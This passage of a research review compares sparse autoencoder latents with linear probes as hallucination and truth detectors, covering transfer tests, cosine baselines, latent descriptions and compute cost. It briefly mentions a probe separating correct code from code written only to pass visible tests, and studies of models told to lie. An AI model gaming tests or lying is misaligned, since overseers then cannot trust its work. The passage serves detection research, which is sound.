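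Linear probes trained only on RAGTruth did better on HaluEval, though again unevenly. Rathmayr and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. The high scores on question answering may be partly due to surface differences in HaluEval's invented answers. The low scores on summaries are more surprising, since RAGTruth also includes summaries.

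*TriLens* (2026) trained detectors on each of four benchmarks and tested them on the other three. SAPLMA's average AUROC fell from 0.778 to 0.678. The paper's own detector, which measures how uncertain the model's prediction of the next token would be at each layer, fell only from 0.907 to 0.848. RAGLens averages 0.83 when trained and tested on the same dataset, and about 0.68 across six pairings of different training and test datasets. The benchmarks differ, so these results aren't directly comparable, but they don't suggest that latents transfer unusually well to new datasets.

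### Checks for a transfer claim

We can learn little from a detector's failure to transfer unless it works on new examples of the kind of data it was trained on. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's transfer table, a detector trained on RAGTruth scored 0.44 on RAGTruth itself, so its poor scores on the other datasets are not evidence about transfer.

A detector's results need to be compared with those from simple shortcuts, such as using only the task, the model that wrote the answer, or the answer's length. Length alone gives an AUROC of 0.66 on RAGTruth. Rathmayr and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, which lowered their probe's score slightly, from 0.894 to 0.881. It would also help to compare only answers from the same task and the same model. Rathmayr and colleagues report results for each task and for each model, but neither they nor Xiong and colleagues report them for each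 combination of task and model.

Training and test data can also share documents or questions in a way that real use won't. RAGTruth gives every document to all six models, so leaving out one model's answers still leaves the documents they were based on in the training set. When Rathmayr and colleagues removed those documents too, leaving out a model changed the average AUROC by only 0.003, which is good evidence that their probe doesn't need to be trained on answers from the model it is tested on. Nourbakhsh and colleagues split their questions into training and test sets before rewording them, so no version of a test question could appear in training.

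A detector's performance can depend more on where the wrong answers come from than on which benchmark is used. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own detector, a logistic regression on the differences between layers, had an AUROC of 0.96 on the answers supplied with HaluEval, but only 0.62 when they reran it on answers that the model had written freely.

A test on new data should use detector settings chosen on other data, including the layer, latents and pooling. This applies even to methods that need no training. With Llama-3-8B, ReDeEP's AUROC on Dolly was 0.62 when its settings were tuned on Dolly and 0.50 when they were tuned on RAGTruth.

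To show that latents transfer better, a paper also needs to compare them with a linear probe that has the same training answers, access to the same tokens and equal tuning. Linear probes vary so much between training samples that both detectors should be trained on several samples, and the paper should give an interval for the difference between them. Mismatched numerical precision can also distort the comparison. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally computed training and test activations at different precisions, AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16.

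A detector's ranking and its cut-off need separate tests. Rathmayr and colleagues' probe had an F1 of 0.76 on all of RAGTruth at a cut-off of 0.5. On answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which are wrong about 10% of the time, its F1 at the same cut-off was 0.40, although its AUROC, which measures ranking, was still above 0.8.

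## How closely do SAE latents match supervised truth directions?

The few studies that have compared SAE latents with supervised directions found that single latents match only loosely and that groups of latents match better. Apparently only one study has projected a truth direction onto an SAE dictionary. A dictionary can contain the information even if each latent matches the direction poorly, because many small contributions can add up to the whole direction.

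### Measuring the match

The usual measure is the cosine between the probe's weight vector w and a latent's direction v:

cos(w, v) = w · v / (|w| |v|)

The cosine similarity between an SAE latent's direction and a supervised truth direction is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Each latent has two directions that could be compared, one in the encoder and one in the decoder. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues that the encoder and decoder directions naturally differ, because an encoder direction close to the average activation would make the latent fire on almost every input.

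In the earlier toy case, a falsehood signal y and an unrelated disturbance n give x₁ = y + n and x₂ = n. A dictionary that separates them perfectly has the decoder direction (1, 0) for y and (1, 1) for n. Measuring y requires computing x₁ − x₂, so the encoder direction for y and the best linear probe are both (1, −1). The probe's cosine with the latent for y is 1 if we use the encoder direction but only 0.71 if we use the decoder direction, even though the latent measures y perfectly.

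The difference of means, which is (1, 0) here, is a better comparison for decoder directions. Another option is to multiply w by the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how the entries vary together. In the toy case, this turns (1, −1) into a multiple of (1, 0). Neuroscientists use the same correction to interpret classifiers trained on brain recordings, as in *Distractor anticipation during working memory is associated with theta and beta oscillations*.

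To compare a group of latents with the probe's direction w, we can find the linear combination of their decoder directions that is closest to w and take its cosine with w. If the decoder directions are at right angles to each other, this equals the square root of the sum of their squared cosines with w. For example, fifty such latents, each with a cosine of 0.14, have a combined cosine of √(50 × 0.14²) ≈ 0.99. Checking latents one at a time can therefore miss that the dictionary contains nearly all of the probe's direction.

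A third option is to ignore directions and check whether the probe and the latent give similar scores on the same examples. For two linear scores, w · x and v · x, the correlation is

wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw × vᵀΣv)

where Σ is the covariance matrix. This can differ greatly from the cosine. Suppose that x₁ has a standard deviation of 10 and x₂ has one of 0.1, and that the two are uncorrelated. The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8, but their scores have a correlation of 0.998, because x₂ hardly varies.

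Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared plain and covariance-weighted cosines between truth probes for Llama-3.3-70B. They trained probes on one kind of statement, such as definitions or facts about fictional worlds, and tested them on others. The plain cosine between two probes explained 56% of the variation in how well they transferred, while the covariance-weighted cosine explained 98%. The second fit is so close partly by construction, since a probe whose scores correlate with those of an accurate probe almost has to be accurate too. Still, the result shows how misleading plain cosines can be. The activations varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192, so much of a plain cosine depends on directions that barely affect the scores.

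The activation threshold in SAE latents is another reason that similarity in decoder direction and similarity in firing can disagree. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that, even if the SAEs reconstruct every activation exactly, two latents can have the same decoder direction and never fire together, or have orthogonal decoder directions and always fire together. Real latents are usually less extreme. When Leask compared latents from two GPT-2 SAEs, the two kinds of similarity agreed well where the decoder cosine was above 0.5, with one explaining 87% of the variation in the other. However, a truth probe's best match may have a cosine well below 0.5.

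The sign of the cosine also matters. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy network whose features are known. The network stored some pairs of features as opposite directions, and the SAE learned a single latent for each pair. That latent fired whenever one feature was present and never for the other, although its cosine with the other was almost −1. True and false are likewise opposite ends of a truth direction, so a latent with a cosine of −1 to a falsehood probe would fire on true statements and not on false ones. Absolute cosines alone would not show which of the two a latent detects.

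### What chance alone produces

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. For Gemma-2-9B, whose activations have 3,584 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.017. The best match in a large dictionary will be much higher than a typical one, reaching about 0.08 with 131,072 random latents. A cosine of 0.14 is therefore small, but well above what chance would produce.

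Groups of latents need a higher baseline than single latents. The best combination of the 50 closest matches among 131,072 random directions has a cosine of about 0.41 with the probe. Any 3,584 linearly independent directions can rebuild the probe perfectly, whatever they represent. A group's high match therefore means little unless it beats that of an equally large group picked the same way from random directions.

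Even this baseline may be too easy to beat, because real latents aren't spread out at random. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) finds that decoder directions in a Gemma Scope SAE lie closer to their nearest neighbours than random ones would. Activations also vary mostly along a limited number of directions, and probes and latents are both likely to align with these. In a space of only 100 dimensions, the best match to a probe among 131,072 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.43.

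Bal computed difference-of-means directions for 83 unrelated concepts in GPT-2 small and looked for the nearest latent to each. The same latent was nearest for eight of them, including astronomy, cryptography and law, with absolute cosines between 0.30 and 0.70. Being the nearest latent to a concept's direction is therefore weak evidence that the latent represents that concept. The overlap was worse when the prompts followed a template, as they do in many datasets of true and false statements. A better baseline for a truth probe would be the same latents' cosines with probes for unrelated concepts, trained on similar text.

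### Splitting a probe's score into contributions

Cosine similarity doesn't account for how strongly a latent fires. The earlier decomposition of w · x does, because each latent contributes its activation times w · dᵢ. If w and the decoder directions have length 1, a latent with a cosine of 0.30 that fires at 0.5 contributes 0.15. A latent with a cosine of 0.05 that fires at 20 contributes 1.0, almost seven times as much, even though it would rank far lower by cosine.

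A latent may also contribute a lot to every score without helping to separate true from false. To find the ones that help, we can subtract the average score of the true statements from that of the false ones:

score gap = Σ Δfᵢ (w · dᵢ) + w · Δe

Here Δ is the average over false statements minus the average over true ones, so the SAE's constant b_dec cancels. Each term in the sum is one latent's share of the gap, and w · Δe is the share from the reconstruction error e, the part of the activation that the latents don't capture. Shares can be negative, so a few large ones may partly cancel each other.

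Feeding the truth direction into the SAE's encoder, as though it were an activation, does not work. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) shows why, using a difference-of-means direction for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in Gemma 2 2B. Four of the five latents that fired most strongly were the same as for a vector of zeros, and the strongest had an activation of 95 for the direction and 89 for the zeros. The direction is so short compared with a normal activation that the encoder's constants, b_enc, mostly determine the result.

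Making the direction longer doesn't fix this, because subtracting the averages removes components that normal activations always contain. The encoder also can't output negative values. Of the latents that fired on Mayne and colleagues' prompts, 51% fired more strongly on the negative examples, so their correct coefficients are below zero. One latent that rarely fired on either kind of prompt was active in the decomposition only because it pointed roughly opposite to one of these latents. Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the original activations before subtracting, which is how the formula above obtains Δfᵢ.

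### Probes and latents for unanswerable questions

Heindrich and colleagues studied unanswerable questions rather than false statements. They measured cosine similarities among the weights of their ten SQuAD probes, each trained on a different sample, and the encoder directions of the latents that best predicted answerability. The probes were very similar to each other, but individual latents were only slightly similar to the probes and even less similar to one another. The most accurate latent was the most similar to the probes, though its similarity was still low.

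Groups of latents became more similar to the probes as group size increased from one to five. Heindrich and colleagues see this as weak evidence that a linear probe learns a specialised direction, which more general latents can combine to form. But similarity would rise with group size for almost any set of directions. For example, five orthogonal directions that each have a cosine of 0.10 with the probe can be combined into one with a cosine of 0.22. The groups were also fitted to labels from the same dataset as the probes, which tends to make the two similar. A control with random directions would show how much of the increase is due to the SAE.

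The strong resemblance between probes is compatible with their very uneven accuracy on new datasets. If two probes have a cosine similarity of 0.9, each has a component at right angles to the other that is 44% of its own length. This component may hardly matter on SQuAD but have a large effect on data that vary strongly along it.

### Projecting a truth direction onto a dictionary

Tiwari and colleagues provide the only direct evidence on truth. They compared the general truth direction from Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler's method with the 16,384 latents of a Gemma Scope SAE. The direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, even though the statements came with an instruction to answer incorrectly.

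One ranking of the latents used only the size of w · dᵢ. Another used a learned mask, which gave each latent's contribution a weight between 0 and 1 and was trained to reproduce the probe's score with as few latents as possible. The two rankings shared only three of their top 16 latents. Removing the mask's top 16 changed the probe's score by 40%, while removing the 16 with the largest w · dᵢ changed it by 16%. The mask should do better because it was trained for this purpose, but the difference confirms that alignment alone is a poor guide to what a probe depends on. The 40% may include contributions that are the same for true and false statements, so it isn't a share of the gap between their scores.

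The latents that matter most to a logistic regression probe also depend on how strongly its weights are penalised, which is why Tiwari and colleagues left these probes out of their main analysis. They compared the 30 most important latents for an unpenalised probe with those for penalised probes. The overlaps they report imply that about 23 of the 30 stayed the same under a light penalty, 18 under a medium one and only 4 under a strong one. All the probes were at least 98% accurate on the training data, but they point in quite different directions because a strong penalty pulls logistic regression towards the difference of means.

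The SAE may also lose the probe's direction. Tiwari and colleagues tested this on another probe, for the model Qwen3-8B, that separates correct code from code written only to pass the visible tests. The SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of this probe's score, and the rest was in the reconstruction error. Removing the latents best aligned with the probe changed about a third of its predictions on reconstructed activations but almost none on the original ones. The SAE they used for the truth direction reconstructs activations fairly well, with an average cosine of 0.89 to the originals, but that average doesn't measure how much of the truth direction is preserved.

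Projecting one direction may also be too simple, because Bürger and colleagues found two. In their account, a statement's activation is roughly

x = t·g + t·p·h + other features

where t is +1 for true and −1 for false, and p is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction g is the general truth direction that Tiwari and colleagues projected, while h changes sign with negation.

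This produces four kinds of statement, at g + h, −g − h, g − h and −g + h. Sparsity favours one latent for each kind, as in feature absorption, because with separate latents for g, h and their opposites, two would have to fire on every statement. If g and h are equally long and at right angles, each of the four latents has an absolute cosine of 0.71 with the general truth direction. None of them is a general truth latent, but adding the directions for true plain statements and true negated ones gives (g + h) + (g − h) = 2g, which matches the general truth direction exactly. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) makes the general point that standard SAE training tends to add extra directions within a multi-dimensional feature instead of using the smallest set that spans it.

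Other studies use SAEs to examine truth without testing whether latents match a probe. *The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) asks a model whether an answer is correct and fits a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to the latents at the end of the prompt, so its truth direction is made of latents by design. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) looks for the latents whose average activation changes most when the model is told to lie, but these may respond to the instruction rather than to falsehood. No one seems to have published a latent that separates true from false statements across many topics and sentence forms. The closest is Ferrando and colleagues' latent for wrong answers, which worked across several types of entity.

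### Why the match might be loose

The model may have no single truth feature, and the probe may combine many cues. Smith and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for their results on harmful requests. For truth, the best support comes from Ying and colleagues. They trained a probe on all their kinds of statement together, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process with new probes. The first five directions were all fairly accurate across the different kinds of statement. After removing these and other shared directions, they found directions that worked for only one kind.

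However, one feature can produce several directions at right angles to each other. In the toy case, removing the probe's direction (1, −1) leaves only the component along (1, 1), which measures x₁ + x₂ = y + 2n. This sum still depends on y, so a second probe would find some signal even though there is only one falsehood feature. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure isn't an ideal way to erase a concept. Their directions for single kinds of statement are harder to explain this way, because a single general feature should work for the other kinds too.

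Alternatively, the model may have a truth feature that **the SAE splits or misses**. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) finds that one direction encodes truth for known facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and that adding dimensions doesn't separate true from false statements any better. An SAE could still split this direction into latents for different topics. If each latent kept the same decoder direction, its cosine similarity with the truth direction would still be 1, but it would fire on only some of the statements. Suvorikova and colleagues show that if a latent were split into four equal parts, each part would have an activation similarity of 0.5 to the original latent.

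Such a clean split would leave high cosines, but Heindrich and colleagues found low ones, although they used encoder directions and a different concept. A messier split would fit their result better. Suppose a latent for false claims about cities has the direction g + 3c, where c is a city direction perpendicular to g and of equal length. Its cosine with g is only 0.32. Another SAE might divide the feature differently. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* finds that, even after its remedy, only 44% to 68% of latents have a close match in a second training run.

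The mismatch could also come from the probe, if its direction is partly an artefact of the dataset, as is very likely true of many probes trained on one dataset. Lee and colleagues' mean-shift direction for supplied answers was nearly at right angles to the one for the model's own answers, so at least one of them must reflect something other than a general truth feature. A good dictionary shouldn't have a single latent for an accidental mixture of truth, phrasing and topic.

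These explanations can all be partly right, but they predict different results:

| Explanation | Where the score gap comes from | New data with different topics and wording | A larger or retrained SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No single truth feature | Many latents for other concepts | The mix of latents changes | Still no truth latent |
| The SAE splits the feature | Latents that each detect one kind of falsehood | Each piece still works on its own kind | The pieces change, but their sum stays similar |
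| The SAE misses the feature | Mostly the reconstruction error | The error still separates true from false | A truth latent may appear |
| Dataset artefact | Latents for style, format or topic | The gap shrinks or disappears | Little change |

The current evidence can't show whether the feature is missing or badly represented. Low cosines are compatible with every row of the table. It would be much more informative to measure how much of the score gap comes from each latent and how much from the SAE's reconstruction error. Researchers could train difference-of-means probes on several sets of statements with matched wording, then measure these contributions on the sets each probe wasn't trained on. Probes for unrelated concepts would provide a baseline. The experiment wouldn't require training a new SAE, because Tiwari et al. and Heindrich et al. used public SAEs of two sizes, with 16,384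 and about 131,000 latents, for layer 20 of the same chat model.

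## What can SAE latents explain that a probe's score cannot?

SAE latents can show what kind of error a detector is responding to, whereas a linear probe's score shows only how likely the answer is to be wrong. But most of the evidence for this advantage comes from a handful of examples, and the written descriptions of latents are sometimes too broad or incorrect. Linear probes can also be interpreted to some extent, since a probe that scores every token shows which words look wrong, and reading the texts it scores highest can reveal what it responds to.

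RAGLens is a good test of the claim because its additive model shows how much each latent contributes to the score. For example, a latent for unsupported numbers might raise an answer's log-odds of hallucination by 1.2, one for invented names might raise them by 0.6, and one for words that the source supports might lower them by 0.3. A reader would then know to check the numbers first. A linear probe's score is also a sum, but each term comes from a single entry of the residual stream, and an entry seldom means anything by itself.

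### A latent for unsupported numbers and dates

Latent 22790, one of the most predictive that RAGLens uses in Llama-3.1-8B, fires just before invented ages and dates. For example, it fires on "of" in "at the age of 34". Xiong and colleagues had GPT-5 summarise 24 examples from RAGTruth, and the model described the latent as responding to "unsupported numeric/time specifics".

They tested this description by giving it to GPT-5 with 24 new examples and asking it to rate, from 0 to 5, how strongly the latent should fire on each. The ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with the real activations, so they account for about 45% of the variation. With so few examples, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.37 to 0.85. The test was also fairly easy, because a third of the examples had top activations and the prompt highlighted the three tokens on which the latent fired most. GPT-5 mainly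 had to judge whether those words fitted the description.

"Unsupported" is the hardest part of the description to confirm. When GPT-5 wrote the description, it was told that the latent was related to hallucination and asked what kind of hallucination the latent detects, which made it more likely to use that word. A latent that fires before any number, supported or not, might get the same description, and it could still predict hallucinations if hallucinated answers contain more numbers.

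Xiong and colleagues ran a better test on another latent in the same model, 37877, which GPT-5 also described as responding to ungrounded numbers. They kept the answer fixed and edited the source. One answer claimed that soldiers could get a medal for service from "January 1, 2021", but the source gave no year, and the latent fired strongly on the date. Its activation dropped when they added 2021 to the source but stayed high when they added 2023. A test on a restaurant's closing time showed the same pattern. The answer's wording never changed, so the latent can't have been responding to numbers or phrasing alone.

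That is good evidence for these two answers, which Xiong and colleagues chose because the latent fired strongly on them. Their third example, about sugar temperatures, is less informative because it lacks an edit that leaves the answer unsupported in a new way. Activation fell when they made the source agree with the answer, but also when they removed the source. They don't report testing a linear probe this way, although the method would work equally well on one.

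They also set latent 22790 to different values just before the model wrote the age or release date, neither of which the source gave.

| Start of the sentence | Latent at −20 | Latent at 0 | Latent at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "at the age of" | 30 | 25 | an unspecified age |
| "scheduled to be released in" | 2016 | the future | an unspecified time frame |

Setting the latent to a high value made the model hedge, so the latent looks more like a signal that a detail is missing than a cause of the model inventing one. But Xiong and colleagues give only two examples and don't compare this latent with others. They also don't show whether 20 is a normal value for it. This matters because the refusals that Ferrando and colleagues produced by steering mostly disappeared when Che and Li used normal values.

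Some latents fire too late to prevent an error. Latent 71784 in Llama-2-13B responds to invented opening hours and ratings, but typically only once the model is writing them. A detector can still use it to flag the finished answer. Because of this delay, Xiong and colleagues mainly correct answers afterwards instead of changing latents while the model writes.

### Do flagged words help a model correct itself?

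To test such corrections, Xiong and colleagues had Llama-2-7B revise its own 450 answers from the RAGTruth test set. One prompt said only that the answer contained hallucinations, and the other also listed the words that RAGLens had flagged. The table shows the share of answers that still contained a hallucination, according to three language models and two human annotators.

| Judge | Answers judged | Original | Bare warning | Warning with flagged words |
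|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 450 | 43.8% | 42.2% | 39.1% |
| GPT-4o | 450 | 37.8% | 36.4% | 34.2% |
| o3 | 450 | 64.4% | 60.4% | 58.9% |
| Humans | 45 | 71.1% | 62.2% | 55.6% |

The human percentages correspond to 32, 28 and 25 of the 45 answers, so flagging words made a difference of three answers. Even if those were the only ratings that changed, three changes in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time. The annotators also agreed with each other on only 78.3% of their judgements. When language models were the judges, the difference was 7 to 14 answers out of 450. The results from all the judges favoured flagging, so it probably helps a little.

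The experiment doesn't show that latents are needed for this. A linear probe that scores every token, such as the one by Obeso and colleagues, could list suspicious words too, but Xiong and colleagues didn't try one. They also left the latents' descriptions out of the prompt, so they didn't test the most distinctive part of the explanation, which is the kind of error the model may have made. The judges counted only hallucinations, so a revision that deleted useful details along with the invented ones would count as an improvement.

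### Finding faults in datasets

Latents have been more clearly useful for checking detectors' training data. Kantamneni and colleagues looked at the latents that best separated the classes in each of their datasets and found two faults in the data.

An SAE latent helped Kantamneni and colleagues find wrong labels in CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The latent seemed to respond to bad grammar but had an AUROC of only 0.76. Many of its apparent false alarms were ungrammatical sentences that had been labelled grammatical. The researchers then had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority verdict disagreed with 25% of the labels. That may overstate the problem, since native speakers disagreed with only 13% in an earlier check.

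On the sentences that appeared to be mislabelled, the single latent was more accurate than a probe on 128 latents, which clearly beat logistic regression on the raw activations. One explanation is that a single latent can't learn the wrong labels the way a classifier with many weights can. Over all the sentences, however, the classifiers were about equally accurate against the language models' verdicts, so the latent must have made more mistakes than the others on the correctly labelled sentences.

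The other fault was in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. A latent that fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts usually ended with a full stop and the human ones more often with a space, so a probe could score well on this dataset without learning anything about writing style.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found similar cues in their data on harmful requests. Besides the question marks, they found formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, which they removed before training their final probes.

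Kantamneni and colleagues later found the same two dataset faults with linear probes. Logistic regression also marked many of the mislabelled sentences as ungrammatical. For the ChatGPT data, they ran the probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and found that it scored punctuation highest. This is a weaker test than finding the faults from scratch, because they already knew what to look for. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the question marks using only linear probes, but concede that simpler methods could plausibly have found the cues given more time.

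A linear probe can't easily separate several cues. Its highest-scoring texts show the combination it responds to most, and a strong cue such as punctuation can hide a weaker one such as length. SAE latents give a list of candidate cues to check one by one. Kantamneni and colleagues regard this as a theoretical advantage. They see the practical advantage as convenience, since Neuronpedia, a public website, already has examples and descriptions for many latents.

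The same kind of inspection could expose shortcuts in hallucination detectors. For example, GPT-5 described one RAGLens latent in Llama-2-13B as an "amenity assertion" detector that spikes on a phrase about outdoor seating. If models often invent outdoor seating in RAGTruth's business descriptions, this latent would predict hallucinations there, but it would also flag true statements about restaurants that do have outdoor seating. The latent's description makes this risk obvious, whereas an AUROC on RAGTruth wouldn't reveal it.

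### How reliable are the descriptions?

An explanation built from latents is only as good as their descriptions, which language models usually write. The description can be wrong even when the latent works well. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identifies places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone using descriptions to remove irrelevant latents would probably have discarded it.

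Language models usually grade the descriptions too. The grader gets a description and some texts, predicts where the latent fires, and scores the description by how well the predictions match the latent's actual activations. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *DECODE* that there is no correct answer to compare the descriptions with, and that different models often describe the same latent in contradictory ways. A low score can also result from either a bad description or a latent with no coherent meaning. They built a tool to help people tell these cases apart, for instance by checking whether a description missed a shared word ending or topic.

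Average scores can also be misleading. Smith and colleagues note that an SAE could have thousands of easily described latents that rarely fire and a few unintelligible ones that fire all the time. Its average score would be high even though most of the latents that fire on a typical text would be hard to understand. The researchers suggest weighting each latent's score by how often it fires.

An accurate description can also fit more than one latent. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analysed 722 latents that human experts had described and found that 82.1% shared their description with at least one other. The description "plural nouns" covered 101 latents. The latents came from many layers and were concentrated on a narrow range of concepts, so a detector that uses one layer may have fewer duplicate descriptions. But RAGLens's latents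 22790 and 37877 come from the same SAE, and their descriptions both amount to unsupported numbers, without explaining how the two latents differ.

McCann proposes testing a latent's description on texts where that latent fires and a similar one doesn't. If a judge given the description can't tell which texts belong to which latent, the description scores about 0.5, even if it predicts the latent's activity well overall.

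A latent can also fail to fire on text that fits its description. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured this without using descriptions. They gave a language model 15 texts on which a latent fired, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many made the latent fire. Of 1,347 latents that scored well on interpretability, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

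Poor quality in the new texts didn't cause these failures. Human judges couldn't distinguish 79% of the texts that failed to activate the latent from its real examples, compared with 83% for further real examples. Average sensitivity was also lower in SAEs with more latents. Only about 6% of the interpretable latents had this problem, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded most of the SAE's latents because they were too rare or didn't fire reliably on shortened texts. So if a hallucination detector's "unsupported date" latent doesn't fire, that isn't good evidence that the dates are right.

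### Latents behind errors introduced by fine-tuning

Besides explaining single answers, latents can help researchers investigate why a model makes mistakes. *MoRFI* (Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas, 2026) studied errors that appear when developers fine-tune a model (train it further on a smaller dataset) on facts it doesn't know. The researchers fine-tuned three models on seven mixtures of question-answer pairs, ranging from 0% to 100% unknown facts. The more unknown facts the mixture contained, the more questions the models later got wrong.

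They then searched for latents whose average activation rose or fell steadily with the share of unknown facts. To rule out chance results, they repeated the search on 1,000 random resamples of the questions and kept only latents that ranked among the 1,000 most changed every time. This left between 160 and 713 candidates per model and direction of change. They steered the worst-affected model with one candidate at a time, tuned the strength for the most promising candidates, and kept the latents that most improved the model's accuracy.

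| Model | Trained on known facts | Trained on unknown facts | Same, after steering with the best latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.3% | 17.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36.0% | 19.1% | 22.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.9% | 15.7% | 21.9% |

A single latent therefore recovered between a fifth and two fifths of the lost accuracy. The gains were nearly as large on new questions. Of the answers recovered with the leading latents, the model trained on known facts also got 72% to 87% right. This suggests that fine-tuning had made some knowledge harder to reach without erasing it.

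Neuronpedia's descriptions link two of Llama's best latents to places, and the questions that improved most were about countries and capitals. These latents seem to represent the subject of the question rather than its truth, which a probe for wrong answers wouldn't have shown.

It is less clear whether these latents explain how the errors arise. The best latents for Llama and Mistral had both become less active as the share of unknown facts rose, yet lowering them further helped, so steering didn't simply undo the effect of fine-tuning. The leading latents also needed changes two to four times as large as the average difference between the two fine-tuned models. Dimakopoulos and colleagues accept that their results don't establish these directions as the mechanism.

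They also compared their method with ranking latents by the difference in average activation between the two fine-tuned models. Their method had rejected some of the top latents in that ranking, and only 11% to 33% of these improved accuracy, depending on the model. The best latent from their method beat the best rejected one in 11 of 12 comparisons. But they picked theirs from hundreds of candidates and the rejected one from 40, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit of looking for steady trends.

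MoRFI shows that an SAE dictionary can give researchers hundreds of specific directions to test, compared with one from a linear probe. MoRFI doesn't flag individual answers, so it can't show whether latents detect these errors better than a probe would.

### What each method costs to run

Both kinds of detector take little compute to run once trained. Llama-2-7B has about 6.7 billion weights and does roughly one multiplication per weight for each token. The table compares this with the computation a detector needs, using the SAE with 131,072 latents from RAGLens.

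| Detector | Multiplications per token | Share of the model's own work |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 4,096 | 0.00006% |
| Linear probe with learned attention | 8,192 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 selected latents | 4.1 million | 0.06% |
| All 131,072 latents | 537 million | 8% |

Xiong and colleagues say that RAGLens needs to compute only the latents it selected. That works for ReLU and JumpReLU, which treat each latent separately. The SAE for Llama-2-7B instead keeps the 192 largest values, so checking whether a selected latent is among them requires computing every latent. Using pre-activations avoids this and also gave better accuracy in the RAGLens tests.

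Even an 8% overhead is far less than that of having another model judge the answer or sampling several answers. Revising an answer also adds much more overhead than detecting the error, because the model has to rewrite the answer.

An SAE probe also needs a trained SAE, so most of the extra work comes before any detector runs. Xiong and colleagues found public SAEs for four of their models but had to train their own for the other three. When developers replace a model, they can refit a linear probe on the same labelled texts, but for an SAE probe they need a new or updated SAE and must select and describe latents again. For checking a dataset, however, Smith and colleagues note that an SAE for any suitable model will do, because the faults are in the data.

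It would take less compute to run a linear probe on every answer and use the SAE only on the answers the probe flags, to split the probe's score into contributions from latents. This would provide explanations while keeping the probe's accuracy, but only if the SAE preserves the direction the probe uses. In Tiwari and colleagues' code example, it mostly did not.
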